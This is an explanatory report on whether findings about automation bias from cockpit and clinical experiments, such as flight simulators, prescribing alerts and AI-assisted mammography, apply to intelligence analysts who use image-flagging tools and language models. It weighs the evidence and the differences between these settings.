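# Do findings on automation bias from medicine and aviation apply to intelligence analysis?

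## What is automation bias, and what does intelligence analysis involve?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of searching and checking for oneself. Most of what psychologists know about it comes from studying pilots and doctors, who have long worked with alarms, autopilots and diagnostic software. Intelligence agencies have the same problem. For example, software marks a vehicle in a satellite image as a possible missile launcher, and an analyst has to decide how much to trust the mark. If she trusts the software too much, she may report a fuel truck as a launcher or miss a launcher that the software didn't mark. Researchers have run few experiments on how analysts handle such marks, so agencies and scholars borrow results from medicine and aviation.

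The wider research on AI advice offers little help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed and rejected AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Pilots and radiologists, like analysts, are professionals doing work they trained for. But an analyst's work differs from theirs in ways that could make the bias stronger or weaker, so findings about them apply to analysts only as far as the work is similar.

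### The terms

A decision aid is any system that flags, classifies, recommends or drafts for a person who then decides. Automation bias can occur without AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system's users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

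Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice from a machine, and an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka described two routes to a commission error. A person may never look at the other evidence, or may look at it and follow the machine anyway. Putting the other evidence in plain view might help prevent the error in the first case but not in the second.

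Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable machine too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Researchers disagree about whether it is distinct from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tied complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the machine for the operator's attention, and concluded that the two phenomena overlap. They found both in experts and beginners. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 more recent studies, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful because a commission or omission error happens on one case, whereas complacency is a habit that builds up over many. Complacency does no harm until the machine is wrong, and an office that seldom learns of the machine's mistakes may not notice the harm even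 then.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that is good enough to accept. The international security scholars Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point to research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose. That is a reason not to assume that analysts will trust machines too much just because radiologists sometimes do. Kahn and colleagues present the US Army's Patriot missile system as a case of automation bias, and the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which algorithm aversion did harm.

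Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a decision aid and how accurate the aid is on the case at hand. Trust in the everyday sense is an attitude, and it is a poor guide to calibration because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Assessing calibration therefore requires observing what people do with good and bad advice, not just asking them how much they trust the system.

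Some invented cases show how each term applies in the three settings.

| | Cockpit | Clinic | Intelligence desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission error | A pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, though the gauges read normal | A radiologist orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow | An analyst reports a launcher because software drew a box round a fuel truck |
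| Omission error | A crew misses a pressure drop that set off no alarm | A radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked | An analyst never opens the one unflagged image that contains a launcher |
| Automation complacency | After months of smooth flights, a crew stops cross-checking the autopilot | A doctor stops reading the doses that a prescribing system has cleared | An analyst stops comparing machine translations with the original intercepts |
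| Algorithm aversion | A pilot ignores a sound terrain warning because of a false alarm last year | A doctor overrides an accurate infection alert on principle | An analyst throws out a correct ship identification because the tool once confused two hulls |
| Good trust calibration | A pilot relies on satellite navigation but checks it against other instruments when the signal weakens | A radiologist leaves tiny calcium deposits to software that finds them well, and hunts for larger masses herself | An analyst accepts machine counts of aircraft on bare concrete and recounts them under snow |

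### Why a low follow rate proves little

Calibration depends on which advice a person follows, and her overall rate of following advice can hide this. Advice can be right or wrong, and she can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. An unflagged image counts as advice to move on.

| | She follows it | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, the mark of algorithm aversion |
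| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a commission error, or an omission error if the machine raised no flag | Appropriate self-reliance |

Raees and Papangelis point out that how often people agree with an AI, or switch to its answer, does not show whether their reliance was appropriate, because neither figure takes account of whether the advice was correct. Suppose a tool gives advice on 100 images and is right on 80 of them. An analyst who follows it 30 times might seem healthily sceptical to her supervisor, but those 30 could include all 20 wrong recommendations. She would then have accepted every error the tool made and rejected 70 correct recommendations. A colleague who also followed it 30 times could have accepted only correct recommendations, in which case he rejected 50 other correct ones but accepted no errors. Telling these cases apart requires the ground truth, the established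 correct answer for each image, which agencies often lack.

The table also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore defines over-reliance more strictly, counting only cases in which someone started with the right answer and gave it up for wrong advice. An analyst who had already mistaken the truck for a launcher before she saw the tool's box made an error that the tool did not cause. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to ask for a judgment, show the advice, and then allow a revision, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. When the boxes appear together with the image, there is no first judgment to record, so an agency that wanted one would have to make its analysts look at the image without the boxes first.

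### What a flag is worth

How much an analyst should trust a flag depends partly on the tool's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of cases without a target that it leaves unflagged. For a given tool, raising one lowers the other. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for American intelligence analysis, gives the example of an airport that raises its alert level. The same bag that passed yesterday gets a second inspection today. The stricter standard lets fewer dangerous bags through but stops more harmless ones.

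The other part of the answer is target prevalence, the share of cases that contain what one is looking for, which doesn't depend on the tool. In North American breast screening it is about 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and launchers in a day's satellite images of a desert could well be rarer. Prevalence largely determines the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that contain a real target. When targets are rare, even a small error rate on the many empty cases can produce more false flags than there are real targets. The National Academies therefore expect even a good AI system to produce many more false alarms than true finds when it looks for something rare. An analyst who dismisses most of such a system's flags may be well calibrated, or she may have started dismissing real targets too.

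Target prevalence can vary independently of the machine error rate, which is the share of cases the decision aid gets wrong. For example, a tool may rarely err in a region full of launchers but err on one in five images in a region with none.

### How an intelligence judgment comes about

A radiologist reads a scan and reports to the doctor who asked for it, whereas a report of a vehicle in a satellite image goes through more steps before anyone acts on it.

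Intelligence work begins with collection. Satellites photograph a site, while other parts of the agency intercept communications, talk to informants or search public material. Because someone chose where to point the satellite, the images are not a random sample of the world. Technicians and software then process the material by aligning the images and transcribing and translating the intercepts. In imagery analysis, a specialist searches the images, identifies a vehicle, for example, and compares what they see with earlier images of the same place. Up to this point the work looks much like radiology, and the National Academies treat a tumour missed in a scan and a missile site missed in a satellite image as versions of the same error.

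All-source analysis combines imagery, intercepts, human reports and open sources. It goes beyond identifying an object to judging what its owners are doing with it. The launcher may be there for an exercise, for an attack or for show. In an essay that the CIA (2026) published in its journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University says the core of this work is sensemaking, in which analysts form hypotheses, weigh competing interpretations, decide how confident to be, bring disagreements into the open and build a consensus. She warns that analysts may give text from generative AI too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and may accept it uncritically when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. Her concern is informed by knowledge of the profession, but she reports no experiment that measures the problem.

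Her example also does not fit the definitions neatly. A box drawn round a truck is either right or wrong, but a machine-drafted paragraph may contain a dozen claims, only some of which are sound. An omission error at this stage could be a hypothesis that nobody thought of because it was not in the draft.

According to the National Academies, the analyst next takes the formal report through review, which involves coordinating it with colleagues, setting out the sources so that other analysts and policy makers can follow them, and then revising and defending the text in response to edits. The agency then delivers the report to a minister or a commander, who reads that an adversary has "probably" moved launchers to the site. That reader may never see the picture, and may have no way to tell that the judgment began with a machine's flag.

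### Five differences, and two ways to carry over

Five features of this work could change how people treat a decision aid.

Intelligence analysis differs from medicine and aviation in several ways. The events analysts look for, such as launchers on the move, coups and terrorist plots, are uncommon. Machine errors are also uncommon when the tool is good, so an analyst may get little practice at spotting either. A pilot may have seconds to respond to a warning, while an analyst may have minutes on one day and weeks on the next. Analysts also often get poor feedback. A biopsy can settle a radiologist's doubt, but the truth about a vehicle in a closed country may take years to emerge, if it ever does. Several people review an analyst's judgment before it leaves the agency, and they may catch the machine's mistake or simply approve it. Finally, analysts face adversaries who practise denial and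 deception, which means hiding what is true and planting what is false. Foreign armies use decoys, for example, and these can fool both the software and the analyst.

A finding from medicine or aviation can apply to intelligence analysis in mechanism, if the same process operates there, and in magnitude, if the effect is also similar in size. The National Academies trace many medical errors to the limits of attention and perception, and add that there is "every reason to believe" the same is true of intelligence analysis. This claim about mechanism is plausible, since analysts and radiologists have similar limits of vision and memory, but it includes no estimate of the effect's size.

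Specific error rates apply less well to other settings than the general finding does. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students followed, on average, about four of the six wrong prompts from their decision aid, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were accurate. An agency can conclude from this that people will sometimes follow a machine against better evidence, but not that its analysts will accept two out of three wrong flags. That rate is specific to those students, that display, and an aid that handled 88 of 100 events correctly.

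A mechanism that causes automation bias may also have a stronger effect in intelligence analysis than in medicine or aviation. Romeo and Conti, citing an earlier review, report that undue trust grows as a machine's output becomes harder to verify. If that holds for analysts, who cannot inspect a vehicle in person, they might defer to a tool more than a radiologist who can order another test. But they might defer less if high stakes make them wary of the tool. Only measurements of analysts using their own tools on their usual mix of targets could establish the size of the effect.

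## What did the cockpit and clinical experiments find?

Writers on intelligence borrow mostly from experiments in flight simulators, simulated prescribing and mammogram reading. In these experiments, people with a faulty decision aid often made errors they would not have made alone, but how often varied widely. In one, doctors gave up a right answer after seeing advice in about 5% of their decisions. In another, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers set up the experiments, so the figures mean little without those details.

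### Flight simulators

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a test of professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a false report. In the best-known case, a message falsely warned of an engine fire, and pilots shut down the healthy engine.

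The pilots' own accounts of these decisions were unreliable. They tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who had seen only a fire message might sincerely recall other signs of fire. An agency that asks its analysts after a mistake whether they checked the machine's output could likewise get honest but false answers.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and it may mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

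Pilots also miss things when they have no automation at all, so a missed event does not show that the automation caused the miss. That takes a comparison group. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center provided one in an experiment with students, which they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

Eighty undergraduates took part, half with an aid and half without. According to Skitka's NASA report, each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. For students with the aid, a message announced most events and recommended a response. No message appeared for six events, and the message gave a wrong instruction for another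 six. Skitka's team had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups faced the same events, so the aid itself must have made the first group less watchful. Students with the aid also followed about four of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. There is no comparison figure for these errors, because the students without an aid never saw the instructions.

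The trade magazine Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) column took the disparity as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but students with the aid did better overall. They handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students had responded the same way at higher failure rates, the aid would have stopped improving total scores once it failed on about one event in five.

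The students later guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Their over-reliance therefore did not come from an inflated opinion of the aid either. The aid also did not free up their attention for other work. They steered no better than the students without it and rated the session as equally difficult.

The student experiment counted errors on single events, while the earlier *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, examined how complacency builds up over time. Forty volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with a constant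 system were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. This suggests that people check a machine less when its performance is predictable, whether that performance is good or poor.

The effect disappeared when volunteers only had to monitor the system and did not also have to steer and manage fuel. They caught its failures well whether or not its reliability varied. From results like this, many researchers concluded that automation bias occurs only when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The experiments on prescribing make that conclusion harder to believe, so an analyst who works through one image at a time may still be prone to the bias.

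### Prescribing

Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on clinical decision support in *Automation bias* (2012). Where they could pool results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That increase is relative, so if doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong.

In 2014 the same researchers published an experiment with 26 British general practitioners. Each doctor prescribed for 20 written cases, saw simulated computer advice after each one, and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in 6 of the 20 cases. Doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all decisions, and from wrong to right in 13.1%. Their accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%, so the advice helped more than it harmed despite these errors.

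Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found far larger effects with a different design. Their participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees, who would soon be prescribing as junior hospital doctors. Each student read nine patient histories and entered a list of medicines for each patient into a simulated prescribing system. Every list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts in three cases and correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another three. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one, so each of these cases could produce both an omission error and a commission error.

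Without alerts, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, and faulty ones raised it to 78%. Students wrongly withheld the safe medicine in 7% of cases without alerts and in 64% when an alert warned against it. Every alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference, which Lyell and colleagues had told the students to check every time and to trust over the alerts.

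The students showed automation bias while working on one prescription at a time, so the bias doesn't require a pilot's workload. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference, and neither did giving them longer cases, with 17 pieces of clinical information instead of 6. But without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 48% of the long cases and 46% of the short ones, so the long cases were hardly any harder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a difficult task would make people rely on the machine more. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the bias may depend on how hard it is to verify that the machine is working correctly, which would explain why some single tasks produce it and others do not.

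The students had little chance to learn how accurate this system was. They saw alerts in only six cases, and the alerts were faulty in three of those, although the researchers had described the system as highly accurate. Only 6% of the students had previous training in electronic prescribing. A doctor who has used the same software for years may have learned which alerts to ignore, or may have stopped reading the alerts altogether.

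Lyell and colleagues counted every prescribing error, including slips that had nothing to do with the alerts. There were 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones. If every error is treated as equally serious, these totals imply that the system would have to be faulty in about 40% of cases before the students would do better without it. For the flight simulator students, the threshold was about 20%. They needed their aid less because they missed almost nothing without it, whereas the medical students working alone missed half of the dangerous prescriptions. An agency would therefore need to know how well its analysts do unaided, as well as how much harm an aid does when it fails.

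### Reading scans

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in the breast. The category helps determine what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

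| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but even these radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

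The table compares radiologists' accuracy after right advice with their accuracy after wrong advice. It has no results for radiologists reading without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is harm from bad advice, although people who quote these numbers often attribute all of it to that. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right alone (an invented figure), bad advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points, and the other 30 points of the difference came from good advice raising it.

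Another mammography experiment from 2023, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, produced much the same pattern. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. This time, however, experience made no significant difference.

Two more recent experiments had the same radiologists read with and without AI, which allows a direct measure of harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working without the AI and 23% when they could see its mark. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings,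 so the result does not establish that experts are immune. Taken with the mammography experiments, though, it suggests that how much experience protects readers depends heavily on the task.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also studied what happens when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, so that the reader has no mark to examine. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 sets of mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included many of the product's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 harmless cases it had marked.

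On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these images, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that readers searched less thoroughly where the AI had marked nothing. On the harmless cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity improved from 21% to 39%. The radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from AuntMinnie, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when working alone, but only two did with the AI's three marks on the screen. The AI had scored those marks at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

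With the AI, readers recalled fewer women whose cancers it had missed, and also fewer healthy women. Both results could also have arisen if readers had become more reluctant to recall anybody in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. The eye movements count against that explanation, because they changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. But the changes were small, and a general reluctance would show most clearly on harmless cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, of which the set contained only six. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists that small number among the study's limits, along with the use of a single company's software and the readers' lack of practice with AI.

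Comparing the experiments that have an unaided baseline gives a better idea of the harm than Dratsch and colleagues' numbers do.

| Source | Error | Without the aid | When the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students miss an event | 3% | 41% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Medical students prescribe a dangerous medicine | 49% | 78% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Medical students withhold a safe medicine | 7% | 64% |
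| Taib and colleagues | Readers miss a cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Taib and colleagues | Readers recall a harmless case | 79% | 61% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Inexperienced readers suspect a harmless scan | 37% | 77% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Very experienced readers suspect a harmless scan | 37% | 37% |

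The three rows in which the aid missed a real problem all show a rise of between 29 and 38 points, which is fairly consistent for tasks as different as watching gauges and looking for tumours. The rows in which the aid raised a false alarm range from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 18. These results suggest that people respond much less predictably to a false flag than to a missing one, perhaps because they can inspect a flag and decide that it is wrong, whereas nothing prompts them to inspect a place the aid did not flag. For an imagery analyst, a launcher that the aid fails to flag may therefore be a more consistent danger than a false flag. However, there are few rows, and each reflects one interface and one set of cases.

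### Why the effects range from 5% to 60 points

The experiments disagree partly because the researchers used different denominators. Goddard found that doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of 520 decisions, or 5.2%, but most of those decisions involved good advice. The advice was wrong in 156 of them, so if all 27 switches followed wrong advice, the rate in those cases was about 17%. The doctors started with a right answer only about half the time, so they probably had one to abandon in roughly 80 of the 156 cases, which would raise the rate to about 34%.

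In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 points lower when the suggestion was wrong, but only 12 of the 40 test mammograms had wrong suggestions. Averaged over all 40, the gap is 18 points. If the suggestions had been wrong on one mammogram in 50, and radiologists had followed the wrong ones just as readily, their overall accuracy would have fallen by about 1.2 points. Researchers plant many errors because measuring the effect at a realistic error rate would require thousands of cases, so the totals from such experiments do not describe ordinary work. How readily people follow rare errors is a separate question, as is the effect of making the targets themselves rare.

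The experiments also differ in how much reason they gave people to trust the machine. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists 10 correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Lyell and colleagues told participants that the aid was highly accurate. The students in Skitka's experiment were warned that the aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so automation bias does not require a run of early successes. Early successes may well make the bias stronger, but Dratsch and colleagues had no group that skipped the 10 correct suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect those suggestions produced.

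A faulty aid can lower performance more on easy tasks, such as reading the gauges, than on hard ones, where people already do badly alone. But people also have more reason to take advice on hard tasks. A doctor who is unsure of a prescription and defers to a system that is usually right is behaving sensibly, even when the system turns out to be wrong. In Goddard's prescribing experiment, doctors were more likely to switch prescriptions when they were less confident and when the case was harder. A high rate of following wrong advice is therefore weaker evidence of bias on hard cases than on easy ones. The cockpit result is strong evidence of bias because the students had an instrument in front of them that they knew to be right.

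The plausibility of the planted error probably also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, so that the errors would still look believable. A radiologist who accepts such a rating may have been wavering between the two categories anyway. The drug alerts in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues were a cruder test, because a panel of doctors and pharmacists had made sure that each medicine was either clearly dangerous or clearly safe. Mislabeling a fuel truck that looks like a launcher from above is closer to the mammogram errors. An analyst who accepts that label has made a smaller misjudgment than one who accepts a launcher label on a bus.

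Finally, some experimenters asked people to decide before seeing the advice. Goddard's doctors did this and changed relatively few right answers to wrong ones. The pilots, the students, and the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues could see the machine's output while deciding. Deciding first may make wrong advice easier to resist. It also lets experimenters exclude mistakes that people had already made alone, which can make the measured effect smaller. Nobody has tested these two explanations by running Goddard's cases both ways, so the small effect in that experiment is only suggestive evidence that deciding first protects people.

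People who judge first can still be influenced by the machine afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed a category, the reasons they gave were divided fairly evenly among having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. An experiment that counts right and wrong answers would miss these changes in confidence. They could matter a good deal in intelligence work, since an analyst reports a level of confidence along with the judgment, and a commander may act on "almost certainly" but not on "probably".

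### What work from 2025 and 2026 has changed

The aviation experiments are more than 25 years old. The students in Skitka's experiment used a 486 personal computer, and their aid produced short text messages about gauges. Newer studies have confirmed the basic finding with much more capable tools. Taib and colleagues used a commercially available product and mistakes it had really made, which answers the complaint that earlier mammography researchers had invented theirs. The proportion of mistakes was still artificial, at 28 of 60 cases, and two-thirds of the cases contained a cancer.

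*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the two main mammography experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong and missing prompts, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. It classes each experiment as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design too limited to be conclusive. That seems right, and applying the numbers outside radiology calls for even more caution.

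Sánchez also describes an experiment suggesting that the bias may not be specific to automation. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributing it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent either way. If this result generalizes, much of what these experiments measure is how people take advice when they are uncertain, and an analyst might be just as willing to accept a wrong label from a respected colleague. The flight simulator evidence is different, since students with the aid also missed events about which it had given no advice.

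In the newer work, training has not reliably prevented automation bias. In a trial with a language model, physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when the model's suggestions contained planted errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the loss of accuracy without eliminating it.

The largest revision is to the balance of benefit and harm. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure. Its sensitivity was also higher (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and its specificity was the same. The trial involved real patients, and the AI made mistakes at its normal rate.

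This is compatible with the results from Taib and colleagues. Suppose readers find 71% of cancers alone, and with an AI they find 95% of the cancers it marks and 39% of those it doesn't. The 95% is an assumption, and the other two figures come from the cancers the AI missed in the eye-tracking study. If the AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, readers find about 89 with it, compared with 71 alone, but they do much worse than before on the 10 it leaves unmarked. The AI would have to miss more than four cancers in ten before readers did better without it.

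A hospital can reasonably accept that trade-off if the cancers the AI misses are not unusually dangerous. An intelligence agency would also have to check whether the launchers its software leaves unmarked are unusually dangerous, which it could not tell from good average performance.

A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign clinics at random and followed each period for only three months, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. If the fall is real, the unaided baselines above may overstate how well people who have used an aid for years would search without it, because most of those baselines come from people who had used the aid little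 or not at all.

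## Which intelligence tasks resemble reading a scan or flying an aircraft?

Searching satellite images for known objects is a lot like reading mammograms, and watching a stream of alerts is a lot like monitoring a cockpit. Other intelligence tasks resemble medical work more loosely. An analyst who gets a software recommendation about a suspicious company is roughly like a doctor prescribing with computer advice. An analyst who drafts a report with a language model such as ChatGPT is most like a doctor using one for an open-ended diagnosis. The older experiments cover the first three kinds of task but not the last.

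### What agencies use AI for

Agencies are interested in AI for all four tasks. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists tools that defence, intelligence and law enforcement bodies had deployed or were developing by June 2024. Some recognise faces and objects in images. The FBI uses AI to help evaluate and prioritise the tips it receives, which are a kind of alert stream. Tools for detecting insider threats give an investigator a reason to look at a particular employee. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise has an internal ChatGPT-style chatbot that helps analysts access the public material it works with.

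The best-known imagery programme is the US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which also supports targeting. Someone using such a system may do two of the four tasks in a row. They might first judge whether the software has identified a launcher correctly, then use that judgment, including any mistake in it, to decide whether to accept a recommendation about the launcher.

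By June 2026, Debora Pfaff had called generative AI a co-author of analytic reasoning in her essay for the CIA's journal. She argues that it can influence how an analyst frames a problem before there is any conclusion to accept or reject. But a list of tools and a description of their influence don't show how often analysts check the output, so we have to estimate the likely size of automation bias by comparing analysts' tasks with reading a scan or flying an aircraft.

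| Intelligence task | Closest counterpart | Possible answers | Cost of checking the machine | Ground truth | Who an error harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching imagery for known objects | Reading a mammogram | A fixed list of objects, or nothing | Low for a flag, high for an unflagged image | Exists, though confirming it may take another source | People near a wrongly identified target, or troops who face a missed one |
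| Watching alerts for warning | Monitoring a cockpit | Raise the alarm, wait or dismiss | Low if the alert points to its source, high when there is no alert | Often arrives soon, if the attack comes | The forces or civilians who needed the warning |
| Assessing a person or company from a recommendation | Prescribing with computer advice | Accept, reject or ask for more | The time it takes to read the file and find independent evidence | Often disputed or never established | The person or company, or the victims of a threat that the analyst dismissed |
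| Writing an all-source judgment with a language model | Open-ended diagnosis | No fixed list | Tracing every claim to its source, then looking for what is missing | Often none when the report is due | Whoever bears the consequences of a misinformed policy |

### Why the cost of checking matters more than the subject

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared experiments from health care with those from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines in places like cockpits and control rooms. They found the bias even in single tasks, which suggests, as the prescribing experiments do, that it doesn't require several competing tasks. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity, which is roughly how much a person has to find, hold in mind and combine to check whether the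 machine is right.

A student in Skitka's flight simulator could check a message by glancing at one gauge. A medical student checking a drug alert had to open a reference and compare it with the patient's history and other medicines. For the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, checking a suggested rating meant reading the mammogram, which was the whole job. If checking an aid takes as long as doing the job without it, the aid can save time only when its user skips the check.

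The volunteers in the simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh became complacent only when they had other work to do, partly because checking took so little effort that they had no other reason to skip it.

If the effort of checking is what matters, "medicine" and "aviation" are too broad to be useful comparisons. Medicine, for example, includes both glancing at a heart monitor and working out why a patient has had a fever for three weeks. An analyst comparing a ship's hull with a reference photograph may have more in common with someone watching the monitor than with another analyst who is using a chatbot to assess a foreign government's intentions.

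A prescribing experiment that recorded how people checked supports this account. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when they had incorrect alerts than when they had no alerts, so the alerts had partly replaced checking. Participants who spent less of their time looking at the references made more omission and commission errors. But this link was only modestly significant, and careless participants may both read less and make more mistakes for other reasons.

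There is more reason to doubt that verification complexity determines how large the bias is. Lyell and Coiera themselves describe a fragmented literature in which few researchers reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The field also has no agreed way of measuring complexity. The idea fits the pattern of results well and is a sensible guide to which experiments an agency should look at. But an agency can't yet use it to predict how many more errors will occur when a check takes ten minutes instead of one.

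### Searching images and watching for warnings

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a well-defined answer that someone can check once enough information arrives. Dstl gives the example of troops working out where the enemy will attack by looking for tanks and radio transmissions. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, depends on human behaviour and has no definitive answer. Imagery search and much short-term warning are puzzles, as are finding a tumour and detecting an engine fire. This similarity is the main reason to take the medical and cockpit results seriously for these intelligence tasks.

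The analogy with radiology is strongest for an analyst who looks at every image, because readers in the mammography experiments opened every case, whether or not the AI had marked it. An analyst with thousands of images may not open them all. If software flags 20 images out of 1,000, inspecting those 20 at half a minute each takes ten minutes, but searching the other 980 at two minutes each takes nearly 33 hours. An agency that bought the software because it had too many images will probably leave most of the 980 unopened.

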